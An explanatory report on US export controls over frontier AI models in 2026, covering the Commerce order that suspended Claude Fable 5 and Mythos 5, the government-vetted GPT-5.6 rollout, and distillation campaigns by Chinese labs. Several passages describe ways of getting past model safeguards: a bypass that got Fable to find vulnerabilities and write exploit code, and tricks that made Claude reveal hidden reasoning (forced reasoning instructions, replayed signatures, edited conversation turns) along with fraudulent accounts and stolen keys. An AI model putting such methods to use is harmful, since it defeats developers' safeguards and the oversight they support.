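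The Remote Access Security Act would partly close that gap by letting BIS regulate remote access to items under its jurisdiction. Mayer Brown's lawyers take the bill as a sign that Congress thinks BIS lacks this power today. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if it passed, the bill would not immediately restrict anyone's use of Claude or GPT, because BIS would still have to write a rule that treats a model as a controlled item.

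BIS has meanwhile gone ahead with a new rule on chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows that the center will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A data center that starts serving such customers later also needs a license, and one that already served them before the rule has 90 days to get one.

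The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. A typical fine-tuning job uses far fewer, though a data center has to add up what it supplies.

This rule is the closest US law comes to Anthropic's ownership test. Alibaba's Singapore unit falls under both because its ultimate parent is in Hangzhou. The November rule restricts how much computing power the unit can rent to run its own models, but it targets the supply of chips and doesn't forbid OpenAI from answering the unit's questions. BIS has left out "commercial recommender systems", such as those online shops use to suggest products, because it considers them less of a security threat.

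Some senators want controls based on the customer's work instead. In an August 2026 letter, Sen. Wyden's office asked BIS to require a license for American dealings with intelligence and security agencies in every country outside a "trusted countries list". This requirement could cover an agency in a country that both developers support, which neither company's country list can do.

### The order of June 12, 2026

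On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organizations that use it to find and fix software vulnerabilities.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12.

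The letter required an individual license before any export of the two models, "including deemed exports", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It therefore covered foreign nationals in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

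That evening Anthropic switched off both models for all customers but kept its other models available. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its ownership rule had been in place for nine months, and it had begun checking some users' IDs in April, but neither measure could separate Americans from foreigners across the whole customer base.

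Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes a fuller account from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the bypass could yield a working cyber weapon, and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

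Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), describing the bypass as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It also said it had received only verbal evidence.

After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If that is right, Chinese intelligence could have had this particular ability without access to Fable.

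The comparison doesn't fully answer the government's concern. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, and only safeguards block those abilities in Fable. A minor bypass on the third day after release could reasonably make officials ask what a better one would unlock. Anthropic replied that nobody had found such a bypass in thousands of hours of testing. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with the company in an open letter.

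The government's earlier dispute with Anthropic makes its motives harder to judge. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had put Anthropic on a security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that the blacklisting had been right. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

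Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He refused to say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He said another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had assessed the risk. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, which he said was not required.

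### Did Commerce have the power?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a license requirement on a single company without publishing a rule or inviting comments. BIS had used such letters for Nvidia's chip exports to China, as HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) points out, but applying one to the use of an AI model was new.

The letter cited two powers. The first lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Reuters quotes an export control expert who said Commerce had never used it before. The second lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in particular countries. Those countries include China and Russia but not Britain or Canada, yet the letter also applied to British and Canadian citizens. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the risk had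 some factual basis but consider a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented.

Both powers depend on something being exported, and Rozenshtein considers three candidates:

- The weights are the clearest case, since they are technology that someone could copy and run. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees who handle them, including some of the people who would have to repair the safeguards.
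- Some answers might qualify. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and instructions for a cyber weapon could meet that definition. Yet the letter covered the models as a whole and did not name any such item.
- Access to the running model is what the letter restricted in practice, and the older BIS opinions stand against treating it as an export.

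Distillation is probably the government's best argument for treating access to a model as a release of technology. If a foreign lab can train its own model on Claude's answers, access gradually gives away part of the technology. Harvard Law Review's essay counters by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, which is possible but hard and inefficient. Despite that possibility, the regulations don't count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The essay argues that the mere chance of distillation shouldn't make access a release either.

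Four members of the House, two from each party, questioned the procedure in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law prescribes for emerging technologies, and whether it had held other models, including open-weight ones, to the same standard.

Legion LegalTech, a customer that had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority. No court seems to have ruled on that question, and one may never have to, because Commerce lifted the order a week after the suit.

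### How the models came back

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick allowed organizations named in an annex "and their foreign national employees" to use Mythos 5, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff but left the restrictions on Fable in place. An Indian engineer at a listed American power company could now use Mythos, while an American at an unlisted company could not.

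*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that on June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, including for deemed exports. Fable returned for users worldwide the next day. In exchange for the withdrawal, Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious use. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane's lawyers note that Commerce set no criteria for doing so and no appeal procedure.

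None of the three promises mentions nationality. The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming work more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and found both extraordinarily strong. That finding casts doubt on the order's assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed.

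There is no good evidence that Anthropic ever ran a nationality check to satisfy the order. Some accounts date the models' return earlier, and one minor site, Tech Jack Solutions (2026), reported that they were back by June 19 with nationality controls. Anthropic's own timeline contradicts this, as do the House members' letter of June 18, which refers to Fable's continued absence, and Lutnick's letter of June 26, which would have been unnecessary if the models had already returned.

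Foreign members of Project Glasswing waited longest. When Fable returned to users in Paris and Tokyo, Anthropic had restored Mythos only for a set of US organizations and was still "coordinating" with the government over the rest, including its international partners. No license was required by then, so the partners' access depended more on the informal understanding with Washington than on the law. On July 1, Anthropic announced in a short update that access to both models was restored, but it didn't mention those partners. It doesn't seem to have announced when, or whether, each of them got Mythos 5 back.

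### The approved customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. The request is some evidence that the June order was not only about Anthropic, though the government did threaten Anthropic with prosecution and only made a request of OpenAI.

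OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which cites an article in The Information. Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to go ahead until more agencies had agreed. The preview began on June 26, the day Commerce partly readmitted Mythos.

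OpenAI sent the government names of customers, and the government gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). Publicly, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government and didn't want such a process to become the long-term default. Neither side published criteria, so an excluded customer could not know whether the reason was its country, its owners or its line of work.

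The full release followed in July, after more testing by CAISI. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* called this a green light. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and pointed to Trump's June 2 executive order, which sets up voluntary testing for up to 30 days before a release and rules out mandatory licensing of new models.

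The denial is legally accurate, because no statute or letter obliged OpenAI to wait, but it is less convincing as an account of what happened. Two weeks earlier, the administration had forced a competitor's models offline, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, calls the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

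### Where company rules and the law differ

The next table compares the law with the two developers' published rules for several kinds of customer. It doesn't cover customers' conduct, since a company can ban anyone who misuses a model.

| Customer | US law in December 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in North Korea | Sanctions forbid the service | Excluded | Excluded |
| A student in Shanghai | No general ban on using a closed model | Excluded | Excluded |
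| A teacher in Ethiopia | No general ban | Accepted | Excluded |
| Alibaba's Singapore unit | May use closed models; limits on large-scale chip rental | Accepted | Excluded |
| A company half owned by a person under sanctions | Sanctions forbid the service | No published ownership rule | Excluded only if the owner controls it from an unsupported country |
| A Russian citizen on a work visa in California | No restriction now; barred from Fable and Mythos from June 12 to 30 | Accepted; can verify with a California driver's license | No published restriction, but some Russians abroad lost their accounts |

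The companies' rules match US law most closely for countries under broad sanctions, such as Iran and North Korea, where companies must exclude most users whatever they think of the risks. For China, Ethiopia and most of the other unsupported countries, the companies choose to exclude users. That choice may be consistent with the aims of US policy, as Anthropic says its ownership rule is, but reversing it would not by itself break export law.

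The row on sanctioned owners shows a possible gap in the other direction. The Treasury's 50 percent rule applies to AI developers as it does to banks. Suppose a sanctioned businessman who lives in Dubai owns half of a trading company there. The United Arab Emirates is on both developers' lists of supported countries, so neither the location test nor Anthropic's ownership rule would block the company. Either developer may still find it by screening customers against sanctions lists. Persona screened individual users' names for OpenAI, but a company's name doesn't reveal a hidden shareholder.

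To comply with the June order, the developer would have needed proof of each user's citizenship or immigration status, which none of these gates collects. Most users had never shown an ID, and those who had might have shown a driver's license, which doesn't prove citizenship. Passports would have identified only the roughly half of Americans who have one, and relying on them would have wrongly excluded green card holders with foreign passports. Employers collect proof of citizenship or immigration status from new staff, but software companies don't ask subscribers for it.

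OpenAI's organization verification checks one person's ID, but a hundred colleagues may then use the business account. A nationality order would require a separate check for each of them, and for the users of every app built on the model. Legion LegalTech's Canadian employees would have failed that check even if the company was American. Whether a company is a foreign person under the regulations depends on where it is incorporated, so a Delaware company wholly owned by a Beijing firm is not one. Anthropic's rule excludes that company, while the June order would have let its American employees keep using Fable.

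The order also can't explain why Russians abroad lost accounts in October, since Commerce had withdrawn it more than three months earlier. If one of those users sued under a discrimination law, Anthropic could not cite the June letter as legally requiring it to treat Russian citizens differently. It would need a sanctions match, evidence about where the user lived, or another reason specific to the account.

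The government gave up sorting individual users by nationality when it chose a workable restriction. For both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, it limited access to a list of approved organizations, and in Anthropic's case it expressly allowed those organizations' foreign employees to use the model. A developer can enforce such a list with ordinary account controls if it knows which organization each account belongs to. OpenAI's business verification and the negotiated contracts that Microsoft uses for its newest models already supply much of that information, and selfie and passport checks add little to it.

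## Do the gates serve the developers' commercial interests?

The gates appear to serve both commercial and security interests, but the balance differs by company. OpenAI's ID requirement was strictest for features such as reasoning summaries, which would help a competitor copy its models. Fear of copying alone doesn't explain Anthropic's ownership rule, which costs the company revenue and also excludes companies that don't develop AI.

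### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". In the version that Google researchers described in 2015, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1. Training changes the student's weights to reduce −Σ *p* ln *q*, where *p* is the teacher's probability for each answer and *q* is the student's. A student that gives both cities 0.5 scores 0.69, and one that matches the teacher scores 0.33, the lowest score possible.

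Customers of a closed model usually see only the text it produces. Most distillation today therefore means making synthetic training data, as the American open-source AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in the Interconnects post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs*. The distiller collects the teacher model's answers and trains the student model to predict them, which is supervised fine-tuning.

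Distillation is common and often legitimate. Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy center at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, points out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that Google distills its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. The dispute is about companies that violate another developer's terms by using its model to build a competing one.

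Reasoning models make especially good teachers because they write out their intermediate steps in a reasoning trace. A student model that sees only that the answer to a math problem is 17 learns little about how to solve the next one. A trace may run to thousands of words, and the student can learn from every step, including how the teacher noticed and corrected a mistake. Developers therefore usually hide the full trace and show customers a summary.

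Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several ways around this. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before answering by adding a fixed instruction to each request. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, used the "signature" that Claude returns in place of its hidden reasoning, which lets Anthropic's servers look up that reasoning later in the same conversation. Moonshot saved these signatures and got Claude to turn them back into text in new conversations.

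A teacher model can also act as a grader. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a list of criteria and used the scores for reinforcement learning. A customer's grader has the same role in reinforcement fine-tuning, but here the model being trained was on DeepSeek's own hardware.

### The first accusations against DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. On January 29, OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled" its models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025). Microsoft's security researchers had seen large amounts of data leave through OpenAI developer accounts in late 2024 and believed the accounts were linked to DeepSeek. Data Center Dynamics noted that OpenAI had offered no proof. OpenAI introduced organization verification less than three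 months after its January 29 statement.

A US House committee concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation to create R1 (Mahmood, 2026, testimony to the same committee). DeepSeek denied part of this in September 2025, when *Nature* published its peer-reviewed paper on R1. Its researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which would have contained AI-generated text.

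Two outside researchers found the denial plausible, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed DeepSeek's paper, could not rule out copying, but he thought other labs' attempts to reproduce R1 suggested that the method worked well enough without it.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI contradicted DeepSeek in a joint advisory in September 2026. They named 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. One of the 12 is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. The GPT-5 entry may refer to later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates can't all be right, and the agencies published no underlying data.

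### The campaigns reported in 2026

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. The memo linked distillation on OpenAI's platform mostly to China and occasionally to Russia, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had hidden behind third-party routers and written programs to collect answers automatically. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, adds that DeepSeek relied on unauthorized resellers. Neither source gives the number of accounts or exchanges involved.

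On the same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts in an attempt to extract Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, which Google detected in real time. Unlike OpenAI, Google attributed such attempts to companies and researchers "all over the world".

Anthropic has published the most figures. An exchange is one request and Claude's answer.

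| Accused company | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | As above |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million | As above |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
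| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Not reported |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |

The first Alibaba figure comes from a letter to US senators that Reuters saw, according to a report carried by Euronext. The two Alibaba figures can't be added together because the periods they cover overlap by five weeks.

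The totals mix copying with something closer to unauthorized resale, because not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

### Replies and doubts

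The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had responded when TechInformed published its article, and Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied in July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), it denied the charges, saying they lacked evidence, and accused the United States of a double standard. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but gave no evidence for this.

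The ministry also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. The dates partly support this for Kimi K3. The American agencies allege that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Because of the June shutdown, Fable had been publicly available for only about 18 days when Moonshot released K3 on July 16. Moonshot could have collected examples for a late stage of training in that time, but the period is too short for copying to account for the whole model.

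Outside experts mostly accept that the copying happens but disagree about how much it matters. The agencies call distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Toner thinks it is probably not the main reason they keep up, because distillation supplies only part of the training data and Chinese researchers are innovative themselves. According to a reader's comment on Lambert's newsletter, Lambert thinks the February figures show that the effect on Chinese labs was real but mixed and that DeepSeek's use of Claude was negligible.

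DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were few compared with Moonshot's or MiniMax's, but that many good ones could still be useful, since DeepSeek had fine-tuned the small versions of R1 on only about 800,000 examples. The 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in two weeks of July are much harder to dismiss, even if many were forwarded customer requests.

Cutting off access might not stop Chinese development for long. The technology blog Interconnected predicts a temporary setback for some labs, mainly independent ones, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to distill from, which reduces the need for Claude or GPT. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download.

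### What an ID check adds

When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. An ID check makes such a move harder, because every new account needs another person's ID.

But a copier can use fewer accounts by sending more requests through each. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged about 860 requests a day, or one every 100 seconds.

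However, heavy use makes an account easier to detect. An ID check may help most against copying by making accounts scarce, so that copiers have to send more requests through each one and the developer's software can find the pattern. The check would add little without that software.

Some of the methods that Anthropic describes avoid the check altogether:

- Resellers used stolen API keys, which carry the verified status of the customers they belong to.
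- SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, for which it needed no account.
- MiniMax ran its own resale service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. An ID check on the shell company's employee would not have revealed the owner.

Anthropic treats identity as a secondary defense, requiring ID when it sees signs of abuse and banning accounts that fail the check. Its other defenses, which don't depend on who the customer is, include classifiers that detect attempts to extract reasoning. Another is a change in Fable 5.1 that stops new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal its reasoning. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers take three immediate steps, none of which is an ID check: detect suspicious activity, subtly alter the answers that suspected copiers receive,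 and share information with one another.

### Sales given up and sales kept

An executive estimated that Anthropic's ownership rule would cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, but doesn't seem to have specified a period. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) also reported the figure. If the estimate meant $200 million to $300 million a year, the loss was 4% to 6% of the $5 billion in annualized revenue Anthropic had reported for August 2025. Anthropic had just raised $13 billion from investors, so it could afford the loss.

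Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who had worked for international firms in China, thought the immediate effect might be modest. He told AFP that the companies concerned were already choosing Chinese AI (RTÉ, 2025).

The rule would pay for itself only if it protected at least as much revenue from imitators as it cost in lost sales. There is little sign that it did, since the largest copying campaigns Anthropic has reported came after the rule. But better detection may explain part of that increase, and copying might have grown even faster without the rule.

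OpenAI and Google kept making the kind of sales that Anthropic gave up, including sales to Chinese companies' Singapore units, as Constantin reports. The value of these sales isn't public. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI confirmed that it supplied Alibaba's Singapore unit, the American agencies accused Alibaba of distilling GPT-5 in late 2025. OpenAI was therefore selling to a subsidiary of a company that was allegedly copying its models. Nobody has shown that the Singapore unit took part in the copying.

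The forum complaints described earlier show that OpenAI lost some sales because customers failed or refused an ID check, but no developer has published how many customers it lost this way. OpenAI limited these losses at first by letting many high-spending customers use o3 without ID. Toner warns that measures against distillation are also likely to flag legitimate activity, which could make American companies less competitive.

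### Chinese offers to excluded customers

Chinese AI companies have quickly tried to recruit excluded customers. In June 2024, OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their API access from July 9. Within days, Baidu offered to move them to its Ernie models at no charge and give them free usage in proportion to what they had been buying from OpenAI. Alibaba made a similar offer, and Zhipu promised 150 million free tokens.

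Zhipu did the same after Anthropic announced its ownership rule in September 2025. It offered Claude users 20 million free tokens and advertised a coding subscription at one seventh of Claude's price. It isn't known how many customers accepted these offers.

Excluding a country can help a developer's future competitors. AFP credited the absence of ChatGPT and similar American products with spurring the growth of Chinese models. Those models now also compete in supported countries. FDD reports that Airbnb and other major American companies have used Chinese open models for customer support and programming. The Chinese ministry cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had asked Washington not to cut off their access to such models.

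Some customers who switched may have ended up with Claude anyway. Moonshot's users thought they were paying for Kimi, but Moonshot forwarded their requests to Claude through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic answered them without knowing who the real customers were.

### Commercial or security motives?

When Anthropic announced the ownership rule, it cited concerns about competition with American and allied companies and about military and intelligence use. A company can sincerely hold both concerns, so it is more useful to ask which one better explains each rule.

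A developer's commercial motive can be to stop others from copying its models or to protect its sales, and these aims often conflict. If a developer mainly feared copying, its rules should be tightest for AI companies and for outputs that make good training data. If it mainly wanted sales, it should exempt large customers and exclude only those who cost more than they pay. If it were mainly concerned with security, it should restrict its most dangerous capabilities and the customers most likely to misuse them, even at a loss.

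| Conduct | Fear of copying | Desire for sales | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding Chinese AI labs | Fits | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| OpenAI requires ID for GPT-5's reasoning summaries but not for its answers | Fits | Doesn't fit | Fits poorly |
| OpenAI required ID to tune a reasoning model with a grader, but not to tune GPT-4.1 nano on examples | Fits | Unclear | Fits poorly |
| OpenAI let many high-spending customers use o3 without ID | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits only if a long billing record signals low risk |
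| OpenAI sells to Alibaba's Singapore unit | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits poorly |
| Anthropic excludes Chinese-owned companies in every industry | Fits poorly | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| OpenAI vets customers for its cybersecurity program | Fits poorly | Unclear | Fits |
| Anthropic excludes Ethiopia and the Central African Republic | Doesn't fit | Fits if serving them costs more than it earns | Fits poorly |

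OpenAI's ID rules are most consistent with a fear that others would copy its models. The rules kept GPT-5's reasoning summaries from unverified customers but did not restrict its answers, however dangerous. Similarly, OpenAI required ID for reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini but not for the methods that researchers used to remove GPT-4.1's refusals. Customers could have used a grader to reward o4-mini for writing its reasoning into its answers, which would have made the answers more useful for training other models, though there seems to be no public report of anyone trying this. OpenAI might reply that its reasoning models were its most capable and therefore its most dangerous.

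The exemption for big spenders suggests a concern for sales, because people trying to copy a model are heavy users too. Yet even big spenders had to verify their identity to see o3's reasoning summaries, the feature most useful for copying. OpenAI seems to have been willing to skip the ID check for these customers until they asked for that feature.

Anthropic's ownership rule is harder to explain commercially. Volvo doesn't develop competing language models, so selling Claude to its engineers would bring in money with little risk of copying. If Anthropic had wanted only to stop imitators, it could have excluded AI companies wherever they were. It already had a way to deal with competitors before it announced the rule. A month earlier, in August 2025, it cut off its American rival OpenAI's access to Claude for breaching its terms, *Wired* reported, but said it would still allow access for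 benchmarking and safety tests.

A broader commercial explanation would include reputation. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports the investment expert Jay Ritter's view that the dispute with Alibaba could make Anthropic look strategically important to the United States before it sold shares to the public. Ritter thought investors would worry more about whether copying threatened its profits. If reputation counts, giving up a few hundred million dollars in sales for goodwill in Washington could be sensible. But sales decisions can't test this explanation, because it treats both making a sale and refusing one as commercially motivated.

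Profit and security motives can't be told apart in the case that developers discuss most, the exclusion of Chinese AI labs. Anthropic reports that a model distilled from Claude can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to it. If that is right, preventing copying also prevents misuse. A developer would then ban these labs, close their resellers' accounts and hide its model's reasoning whether it cared only about profit or only about security.

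Differences between the companies are more informative. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell closed models and all report copying, but only Anthropic has announced an ownership rule, so copying alone can't explain the rule. Anthropic may have had less Chinese revenue to lose than its competitors, or been a more attractive target. Its chief executive had also publicly called for technological sanctions on China, and those views are at least as likely a reason.
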